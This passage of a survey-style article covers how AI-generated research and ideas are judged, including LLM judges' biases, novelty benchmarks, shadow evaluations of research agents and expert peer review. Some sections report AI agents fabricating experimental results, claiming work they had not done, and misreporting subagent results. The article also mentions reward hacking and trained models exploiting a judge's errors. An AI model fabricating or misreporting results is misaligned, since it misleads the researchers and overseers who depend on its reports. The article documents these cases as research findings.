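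Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own responses, is harder to measure because a model's own answer may actually be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, accounts for this by comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer. If other judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, that counts as self-preference, whether or not the answer is good. The researchers subtract each judge's position bias before comparing ranks.

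*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites earlier work that puts self-preference, a model's bias toward its own output, at roughly 10–25%, and recommends using a judge from a different model family. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) did this, using an Alibaba model to rate unusual uses for objects that a Google model had suggested. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.64 with the average human rating. The researchers treated the scores as a noisy ranking and also checked them against measures of how far apart the ideas were. Using a different family removes only the bias toward a model's own output, because judges from different companies can still favor the same kind of answer.

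### How close judges come to expert graders

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compares pointwise judges with human experts on four tasks. Experts had already graded student essays, answers to specialized biology questions, responses to harmful requests, and AI agents' attempts to order DNA online. The table gives the average distance from the experts' scores, as a share of the scale, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and for three nonexperts on each of the first two tasks.

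| Task | GPT-4.1 | Nonexperts |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Biology questions | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | Not tested |
| DNA orders | 3.8% | Not tested |

An error of 13.4% is about two-thirds of a point on the essays' six-point scale. GPT-4.1 was 3 percentage points more accurate than the nonexperts on essays, after adjustment for differences between individual graders. Its 1.5-point advantage on biology could have been due to chance. The researchers roughly estimated that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the nonexperts.

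GPT-4.1 got these results from one prompt containing the task and the experts' rubric. More elaborate methods usually did no better and sometimes did much worse. When a model rewrote the rubric for harmful requests in more detail, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. Breaking that rubric into smaller weighted criteria raised the error to 23.5%. Sharma and colleagues also found that judges agreed less with people when a model had expanded the criteria. Extra structure did help in Wang and colleagues' study, where judges had to follow six connected steps and give 20 separate scores. On the biology questions, scoring one item at a time also helped some of the smaller models.

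The report supports using model judges where experts have already decided what earns each score. It did not test judgments of novelty, and all of its models are now old. A small average error can also mislead. If nearly all the essays deserved a 3 or a 4, a judge that gave every essay 3.5 would look accurate even though it couldn't tell a good essay from a bad one.

### What models count as creative

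A language model judging creativity without a rubric has to use its own idea of what creativity means. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, asked six models to rate the importance of 26 standards that earlier research had found in people's judgments. On average, the models rated 17 of them above the midpoint of the scale. Standards related to novelty were rated highest, and only a few of the 17 related to usefulness, although theories of creativity usually treat the two as equally important.

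If the models judge by the standards they report, they could overrate Simonton's cinderblock airplane, which was new but couldn't fly. Separate scores for novelty and usefulness would let the evaluator decide how to combine them. But a model's stated standards may differ from those it applies, so the researchers also tested the models on real ideas.

The study collected 1,103 ideas from 293 people for solving workplace problems and saving water, and had three trained people and six language models rate them. Individual models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.41 to 0.52. Averaging all six models' ratings gave a correlation of 0.50, slightly below that of the best single model, so the models' errors were far from independent. The ratings from the two models with the broadest reported standards were closest to the human ratings, but six models are too few to establish that breadth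 was the reason.

In a third study, the researchers described 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, sometimes adding a sentence about, for example, the brand or how fashionable the product was. The extra sentence raised people's creativity ratings but left the models' ratings almost unchanged. An evaluator might welcome this difference, since a famous laboratory's name shouldn't make a research idea look more original. All six models were fairly small or cheap, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger ones may behave differently.

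### Building a novelty test from peer reviews

Developers of AI systems that generate research ideas often use a language model to judge how novel the ideas are. They usually write the judge's instructions themselves, and if they check the judge at all, they do so on papers written by people. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how much those choices matter.

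They started with submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted every passage in which a reviewer affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A human annotator agreed with the model on 47 of 50 passages.

A paper counted as novel if the conference accepted it, its average rating was in the top tenth of its research area, and most of its reviewers praised its originality while none disputed it. A paper counted as less novel if the conference rejected it, its average rating was in the bottom tenth, and most of its reviewers disputed its originality while none affirmed it. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The judges saw only the abstracts, without the experimental results.

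The researchers arranged the ideas into two sets. *Human-Only* compares the novel papers with the less novel ones. *Human+Generated* compares the same novel papers with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model received only the name of a research area and wrote each idea in one attempt, without searching the literature. The researchers assumed that every generated idea was less novel than every paper in the novel group.

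The six judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their training data ended before the submission deadline, so it didn't include the reviews. A pairwise judge compared each pair six times, three times in each order, and an even split counted as a tie. A pointwise judge gave three verdicts on each idea, and the majority verdict was the result.

The standard prompt defined novelty and warned the judge not to credit trivial combinations of known methods. One alternative dropped the warnings, and another also dropped the definition. Three much shorter prompts, for pairwise judging only, varied the question:

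- Reviewers at a top AI conference found one of these ideas novel and the other not. Which did they find novel?
- Which of these ideas is novel?
- Reviewers found one of these ideas more novel than the other. Which was it?

### The effect of one sentence

GPT-5.4 chose the human idea in 93.5% of the Human+Generated pairs with the first short prompt, and in 40.9% without the sentence about reviewers. Accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, but the verdict changed on 86 of the 154 pairs (55.8%) because a few verdicts moved in the other direction.

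Those accuracy figures count ties as failures. The table counts them as half right, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge on Human+Generated pairs | Standard prompt | Which did reviewers find novel? | Which is novel? | Which did reviewers find more novel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 44.5% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1% | 95.5% | 77.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
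| GPT-5.1 | 66.6% | 82.5% | 60.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3% | 84.4% | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 94.8% | 45.8% | 62.7% |

The first short prompt worked best for every judge, but it may not have made them better at recognizing novelty. The prompt's statement about the generated ideas was untrue, because no reviewer had ever seen them. Mentioning reviewers may have led the judges to look for the idea that came from a real paper.

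To test whether writing style explained the results, Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short research plan in the same format. The prompts still had similar effects, and GPT-5.4 without the sentence about reviewers fell to 22.1%, counting ties as failures, so style seems an unlikely explanation. But ideas from real papers may be more specific, and rewriting them would preserve that difference.

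Tests on human papers wouldn't have predicted GPT-5.4's sharp drop in accuracy on generated ideas. On the Human-Only pairs, removing the sentence lowered its accuracy by only about 7 points, compared with 21 points for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who tested both judges only on human papers would have picked GPT-5.4 as the more stable one, even though it was the less stable of the two on generated ideas.

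Pointwise judges were also sensitive to the prompt. On generated ideas, removing the prompt's warnings about trivial combinations raised macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "novel" and "not novel") by 12.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but lowered it by 8.2 for Claude Opus 4.5. A prompt that improves one judge may not improve another.

### More searching and more reasoning

A judge might be unstable because it lacks information about earlier work, so the researchers gave the judges five abstracts of related papers for each idea. The largest improvement was 16 points, and most judges improved little or not at all. More reasoning helped even less. Switching from high to low reasoning effort led to a drop of at most 7 points, and some judges improved.

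To see why the abstracts helped so little, the researchers read ten cases that GPT-5.4 judged correctly without the abstracts but incorrectly with them. In some, the model matched each part of a novel idea to a different paper and dismissed the idea as a combination of existing parts. Without the abstracts, it had also identified the parts as familiar but credited the idea for combining them.

In other cases, the judge correctly called a generated idea unoriginal at first, then called it novel after finding that none of the five papers fully covered it. Five papers are too few to show that an idea is new. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, since it defined novelty in relation to the papers provided.

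A better search didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web searches, scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much.

Two systems built to check novelty also did poorly. Idea Novelty Checker finds and ranks related papers before it judges an idea, while AI-Scientist searches repeatedly until it reaches a verdict. Both scored 8 to 29 points lower than the cheapest ordinary prompt using the same model. With Claude Opus 4.6, AI-Scientist cost $78 to judge the human papers and scored 65.2, while a single prompt with low reasoning effort cost $2.43 and scored 73.9.

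### Which idea generator is better?

Developers mostly use novelty judges to claim that one idea generator beats another. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ideas from GPT-5.4 with those from GPT-5.1. Nobody knew which generator was more original, so the researchers counted how often the verdict changed with the prompt. Each change of prompt reversed or otherwise altered between 13.0% and 56.5% of a judge's verdicts.

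Changing the judge's prompt could shift win rates enough to alter a paper's conclusion. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Claude Opus 4.5's ideas won 38.3% of comparisons under the standard prompt and 66.9% under the first short prompt. The comparisons it didn't win include ties, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 often declares. A developer who reported only the 66.9% would still seem to have a clear winner. With the GPT judges, win rates moved by at most 7.1 points.

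### If some of the labels are wrong

The labels for the generated ideas are weak because they rest on the assumption that the whole group is less original than highly rated papers, and a model could occasionally produce an exception. To check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing where the ideas came from. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to choose the human idea in 25 of them. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the generated ones novel.

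This makes widespread errors unlikely, at least for ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But one expert spent about five hours on 30 pairs, and the assumption becomes less safe as generators improve. Among the human papers, the novel ones also had high ratings and the less novel ones low ratings, so a judge could score well by recognizing good papers in general. All the papers came from one conference, and the six judges are older than models such as GPT-6 Astra.

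The judge is unstable whether or not the labels are correct. If it picks idea A under one prompt and idea B under another, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever idea is more novel. Wrong labels could change which prompt looks most accurate, but not whether the verdicts agree. One could object that predicting reviewers' opinions is a different task from judging novelty. The researchers accept that the prompts aren't equivalent, but a developer could reasonably have chosen any of them for the same purpose.

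### Good reasons and poor verdicts

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found that reading a judge's explanation may not reveal a bad verdict. Their benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave numerical scores for novelty. The researchers kept only papers whose reviewers largely agreed, and converted the scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Each judge model receives an idea and about 25 related abstracts, then gives a score and explains it.

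GPT-5 did best of the seven models tested, with a macro-F1 of only 17.2 out of 100. None of the models correctly identified any idea that deserved a score of 1. They mostly gave scores of 3 or 4, another sign of leniency.

Schopf and Färber point out that the scores were usually close to the reviewers', with GPT-5 off by an average of 0.93 points. But the test set has 15 ideas with a score of 1, 60 with a 2, 87 with a 3, 81 with a 4 and 34 with a 5. A judge that answered 3 every time would be off by

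$$\frac{15 \times 2 + 60 \times 1 + 81 \times 1 + 34 \times 2}{277} \approx 0.86$$

points on average. It would beat every model in the study without reading anything.

The explanations were much better. GPT-5 covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. This was partly because its explanations were long, and they also included many valid points the reviewers hadn't made. The percentages may also be somewhat inflated, because one language model merged the reviewers' comments into a single explanation and another compared it with GPT-5's. Still, the models often found the right considerations but weighed them differently from the reviewers, and much of an expert's skill in a research field lies in that weighing.

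### What the paper doesn't show

A judge can also go wrong because it is given only the finished paper. In *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), AI systems wrote machine-learning papers on topics from conference workshops. The coding agent Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments on ten topics, and for eight of them the reported results came from invented or placeholder data.

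According to its logs, the agent often responded to a crashed experiment or missing software by generating plausible numbers and continuing. It did so even when explicitly told not to fabricate results.

The judge in this study was a panel of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could read the code and logs. Human reviewers, who mainly read the papers, noticed some impossible results, such as random sampling that scored 0.65 where it should have scored about 0.5, but the model judge found more of the fabrications. The judge gave an average soundness score of 3.7 out of 10, and the human reviewers gave 4.4. Reviewers could not detect a more careful fabrication, with numbers in the expected range, from the paper alone.

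In the tests where models carried out the whole project, the papers averaged between 7.4 and 7.8 for clarity but between 3.4 and 4.1 for soundness. A judge that let good writing influence its other scores would have scored these papers far too high. The judge's count of eight also depends on its reading of the logs, and ten tasks are too few for a precise rate. The agent is long out of date, but *Into the Unknown* reports the same problem in much newer agents, with about half of their submissions claiming work that the agent had not done.

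Chen and colleagues also had ten experienced reviewers score the papers, two per paper. The model judge differed from a reviewer about as much as two reviewers differed from each other. But with so few papers, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the experiments higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The agent being graded also ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the higher scores could be due to self-preference, leniency or both.

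### What judges can be trusted with

Model judges are safest when they check a specific requirement against evidence they can see, such as whether a paper's numbers match the logs. An expert can quickly verify a sample of these verdicts and leave the rest to the judge. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" instead of guessing when the evidence is insufficient. The expert's sample should come from the same kind of work the judge will grade, such as generated ideas if it will grade an idea generator. A judge used in training needs to be rechecked later even if it passes this check, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's remaining errors.

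A judge can also compare the overall quality of two systems if the difference holds when the order is changed, when a model from another company is the judge, and when several reasonable prompts are used. This condition is hard to meet for novelty, because changing the prompt moved one generator's win rate by 29 points. A 10-point advantage under a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that one system's ideas are more original.

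A specialist should decide whether an idea is new enough to matter, but a model can help by listing the idea's overlaps with earlier work. In RINoBench, fewer than 1% of the overlaps GPT-5 identified were unsupported by the abstracts it was given. A specialist could start from such a list, add the papers the search missed, and judge whether the rest of the idea is a real advance.

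## Human experts as judges of research and ideas

Scientists already decide which papers journals publish and which projects get funding, so they are the obvious judges of AI research that has no answer key. They can write a rubric, which a language model usually applies, but if they judge the work themselves, they can credit strengths that nobody thought to list. Their verdicts also depend on their tastes, how much time they have, and sometimes whether they know that an AI system did the work.

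### Blind review of AI-written papers

In double-blind peer review, reviewers and authors don't know each other's names, so a reviewer can't mark a paper down because a machine wrote it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI systems whose papers went through this process. AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana AI, proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its developers submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, a smaller meeting that is usually easier to get into than the conference itself. One manuscript scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped to prepare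 that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

A paper's acceptance at a conference is weaker evidence of its quality than it seems, because reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

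Suppose that each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and that the second committee rejects half of the papers the first one accepted. The committees then disagree on 25 papers. If both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 37 or 38. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} \approx 0.33$$

The committees clearly did better than a lottery, but a paper near the threshold could easily have gone the other way.

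Developers can also exploit this randomness by using an AI system to produce many papers cheaply, submitting them all, and announcing the acceptances but not the rejections. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one success. Even at 5% per paper, the chance is 40%. Readers can therefore infer little about a system from an announcement that a conference accepted its paper, unless the developer also reports the number of submissions. AI Scientist-v2's developers did report this number, but one acceptance in three submissions is statistically compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

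A typical blind reviewer also spends only a few hours on a paper, may not specialize in its subject, and doesn't have to check every line. The human reviewers in *MLR-Bench* similarly missed some invented results because they mainly read the papers and not the logs. Registering every submission in advance would fix selective reporting, but it wouldn't give reviewers more time or expertise.

### Shadow evaluation

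Kirgis and colleagues propose a method that uses fewer, better-informed judges. In a *shadow evaluation*, an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the findings because they aren't public, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The TabPFN paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and its question was how to detect *distribution shift*, which occurs when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

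The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools and keeps it working. Each agent had $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for the processors that run experiments, internet access and five days. The agents could get reviews of their drafts from another copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. After five days, both agents' papers still failed their own reviews, so the researchers gave them a sixth day. The researchers also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite.

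The authors graded the papers on a conference review form:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The Personas paper got its best score for originality. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful responses can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent created new datasets and found that training on only the style of such responses didn't have this effect, which interested the original authors. But one of them, David Africa, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called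 this "proof by example".

The agents could do the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, apart from the one bug. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their coauthors. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The coauthors' median estimate was a 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better.

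### How the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what a publishable paper needs | Both agents rejected their most ambitious hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data |
| Uncreative responses to flaws in the research design | They answered serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats |
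| Ineffective backtracking | The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent |
| Instruction drift | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them at the conference |

The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It got some positive results from the first method, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents settle on an approach too early. They told the later agents to explore for longer, but the instruction didn't help.

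The agents' failure to use criticism is especially relevant to judging because the criticism was often correct. In its final self-review, the TabPFN agent objected that failed tests of "six hand-designed statistics" didn't rule out other signals, which was essentially Nguyen's complaint. But the agent listed this objection among many minor ones and treated them all as about equally important. Schopf and Färber found a similar weakness in models that judge novelty. The models often raised the same points as human reviewers but weighed them differently.

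In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. This might mean that AI reviewers can recognize weak research even when AI agents can't improve it, or only that this reviewer rejects everything. Both papers were bad, so ruling out the second explanation would require testing the reviewer on good papers too.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each error before the final draft. *Into the Unknown*, in contrast, failed most submissions on integrity. But Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to mislead a reviewer into accepting an unsupported result, whereas the rubric in *Into the Unknown* also penalized papers that merely didn't match their code. The agents in the shadow evaluation also had instructions to double-check their subordinates'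 work.

The coauthors disagreed about what caused the failures. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had reasoned badly or stuck to an early belief. The task may also have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and couldn't just report that they had found no answer. That could have encouraged the TabPFN agent to present its failed attempts as a finding.

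### A second model, and the limits of two cases

To check whether OpenClaw was holding the agents back, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for writing or for fully testing its chosen method. It found and used a dataset with a real distribution shift, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Like the first agent, though, it ended with a negative result, experiments that were too small and no new contribution.

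Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Zero successes in two attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 78%. The low scores are more informative than that figure suggests, because neither paper came close to acceptance. But they are already outdated, since GPT-6 Astra did much better than Claude Opus 4.8 on the research directions in *Into the Unknown*.

The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions, so they may have disliked an approach because it wasn't theirs. Several were also coauthors of the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and some of that team's core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have released the reviews. They have also released the full records for the Personas task, whose original paper is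 now public, so other specialists can check the verdict.

A stronger design would add an outside specialist and at least one more paper on the same question, written by people who hadn't seen the original. If the graders didn't know which paper came from the agent, their scores would show whether they were harsh on AI or on anyone who approached the question differently. But this would require paying skilled researchers to write the extra papers, and the graders might still recognize the agent's style.

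### Thousands of scientists rate ideas

Shadow evaluation takes several days of a few experts' time. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, instead asked thousands of scientists for about fifteen minutes each. They took 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) and invited the scientists who wrote them to rate AI-generated ideas based on that work. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Of the preprints, 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, and the rest in social science and chemistry.

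A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers discarded any puzzle or background that revealed the hypotheses. Then 26 AI systems proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each scientist received the five hypotheses that differed most from one another and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and the scientist's own willingness to adopt them.

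The scientists cared most about whether an idea was likely to be true. In a statistical model of their willingness to adopt an idea, its probability of being true had a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. This preference was strongest in biology and medicine and weakest in social science. Bao and colleagues suggest that failed experiments cost more in the life sciences, which would make caution reasonable.

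Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. The closer an AI idea was to a scientist's own hypothesis, the more feasible and probable, but less novel, the scientist considered it. Resemblance also made scientists more willing to adopt an idea, even after the statistical model accounted for all three ratings.

This finding is directly relevant to shadow evaluation, where the graders also wrote a competing answer. But in the two cases Kirgis and colleagues studied, the graders found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. A preference for familiar ideas would have helped the agents at that stage, so it probably doesn't explain the rejections. It could matter more if an agent answered the question well with an approach the graders had never considered.

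Senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, but they didn't rate the ideas' quality any lower. Someone who asked them only "Would you pursue this?" might mistake their reluctance for a low opinion of the idea's quality. AI ideas in social science received lower ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability than those in any other field. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the field's competing theories, which leave a model with no consensus to imitate.

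The scientists in the survey rated only AI ideas, so their ratings can't show whether those ideas were more or less novel than ones a colleague would have proposed. The claim in the paper's title rests mainly on other measurements. Models without step-by-step reasoning tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same puzzle, while reasoning models' hypotheses varied more. All the models were less likely than scientists to propose a *null hypothesis*, for instance that a treatment has no effect.

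Roughly one person responded for every 18 preprints. Respondents resembled nonrespondents on every characteristic the researchers could observe, but people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply, and the available records wouldn't show that.

Ratings on this scale can also train an automatic judge. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model to predict which of two ideas a scientist would rate higher. On pairs not used in training, the biology version was right 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. For comparison, they calculated from the reviews of 26,731 conference submissions that two reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. Guessing would give 50%.

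The trained model beat that figure on all three qualities, but the two tests aren't equivalent. The reviewers compared finished papers, while the model predicted ratings of short hypotheses by people who had written about the same puzzle. It also learned whatever biases the scientists had. An AI system trained to get high scores from such a model could learn to propose ideas that are probable and familiar.

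### Judging ideas before and after someone tries them

Scientists who rate an idea's "probability of being true" are making forecasts, and the survey didn't test those forecasts. Two earlier studies show how much opinions of an idea can change when someone carries it out.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in language processing to write one research proposal each, and used a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write others on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in a similar style to make it harder to tell the AI proposals from the human ones, and 79 researchers then reviewed them blind. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance.

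The result attracted a lot of attention because it seemed to show that a model could beat experts at having new ideas. The comparison was less demanding than it sounds, because most of the human participants thought of their ideas on the spot and, on average, ranked them only slightly above the middle of their past ideas. The reviewers also agreed with each other only about 56% of the time, in a test where guessing would give 50%.

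For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. They assigned the ideas at random, so the researchers couldn't pick the ones they found most promising. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on an idea and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind.

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI advantage largely disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

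An idea can look less novel after someone tries it, because a researcher can propose a new mechanism without specifying exactly how it will work. When someone builds it, the mechanism may turn out to be a small change to a known method, or the experiments may show that the new part adds nothing. Reviewers of a finished paper can also see whether the researcher compared the method with strong alternatives.

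Testing ideas by carrying them out introduces errors, because a good idea can fail if the person assigned to it lacks the right skills or runs out of time. Random assignment spreads these failures between the groups but doesn't remove them. With 43 projects, the second study could detect only fairly large differences. Both studies tested a 2024 model, so current models might compare differently with people. Even so, the studies show that reviewers' opinions of a proposal are a poor substitute for trying it.

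### Evaluation designs and philosophical arguments

For some work, no experiment would settle how good it is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included tasks of this kind in tests published in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Those researchers are good judges of usefulness because they would use a successful design themselves.

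*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) cites an *MIT Technology Review* account that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The article also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements could be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough to use. A graded scale would then show considerable progress that a count of useful designs would miss.

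In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments, with human ratings as the standard, and did worse than people. Anthropic uses the term *conceptual reasoning* for thinking about questions with little empirical evidence and no practical way to verify an answer. The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) benchmark tests this kind of reasoning with arguments that experts have rated. METR (2026) used LMCA in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1.

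According to Epoch AI, the experts rate arguments using a rubric with seven dimensions, including strength, correctness and an overall rating. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and the benchmark's makers used the agreement between them to estimate that the highest achievable score is around 85.

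One of the dimensions is *centrality*, or how much a criticism matters to the position it attacks. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) includes an example in which a model multiplies strength by centrality to estimate how far a criticism refutes the position. A strong criticism of a side issue, with a strength of 0.9 and a centrality of 0.1, would score 0.09. Simonton's reason for multiplying novelty by usefulness applies here too, since a strong objection to an unimportant point does little to refute the position.

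A model's ratings can correlate well with experts' ratings and still be more lenient. If a model rated every argument 0.2 points higher than the experts did, the correlation would still be perfect. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models look for counterexamples to definitions. The Pope, for instance, is a counterexample to the definition of a bachelor as an unmarried man. Five people and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether 60 of the models' counterexamples were valid. Claude was more lenient, accepting 60% while the people accepted 32% on average.

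Comparing Claude's verdict with each person's on each counterexample gives 300 pairs of verdicts, of which 108 were disagreements. In 96 of those, Claude accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. Overall, Claude still agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, and the totals for Claude imply a kappa of about 0.33. However, a model trained on Claude's verdicts could learn to exploit its tendency to accept counterexamples that people reject.

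Low agreement between people also limits what any score on such a task can mean. If five careful readers can't agree on whether a counterexample works, matching their majority is a modest achievement. A model that disagrees with the majority may be wrong, or it may be right about something they missed, and the only way to find out is to read the reasons it gives.

### Would experts recognize an original result?

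People who doubt expert judges often point to the research behind the COVID-19 vaccines. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions that cells use to make proteins. In the 1990s, most researchers doubted that it could work as a medicine, partly because laboratory-made mRNA caused inflammation. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, found that they could largely prevent this reaction by replacing uridine, one of mRNA's building blocks, with a slightly modified version. The journal *Immunity* published the finding in 2005. The Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines both use modified mRNA, and Karikó and Weissman won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

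Gina Kolata reported in the *New York Times* in 2021 that leading journals had rejected the work before *Immunity* accepted it, and that it received little attention even then. Weissman told Kolata that the reviewers of their grant applications had said mRNA would not make a good therapy.

The reviewers had reasons for doubt besides inflammation. mRNA breaks down quickly, and a medicine needs a way to get it into cells. The vaccines solved that problem with tiny fatty particles that other scientists had developed. In 2005, a specialist could check whether the modified mRNA caused less inflammation but could only guess whether it would ever become a medicine. The experts who dismissed the work were wrong mainly about its usefulness, which was the hardest thing to judge at the time.

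One famous case can't show how often experts dismiss good ideas, because people remember the neglected idea that won a Nobel Prize and forget the many that were rightly neglected. If one strange proposal in a hundred succeeds, a reviewer who rejects all of them is right 99% of the time but misses the one that succeeds.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021) tracked the papers from the 2014 NeurIPS experiment in the years after the conference. Among rejected papers, those with higher review scores tended to receive more citations later, but among accepted papers there was no such relationship. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are only a proxy for importance, and restricting the sample to accepted papers makes any relationship harder to detect. Still, the result fits the mRNA case and the survey by Bao and colleagues,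 in which scientists gave novelty less than half as much weight as probability.

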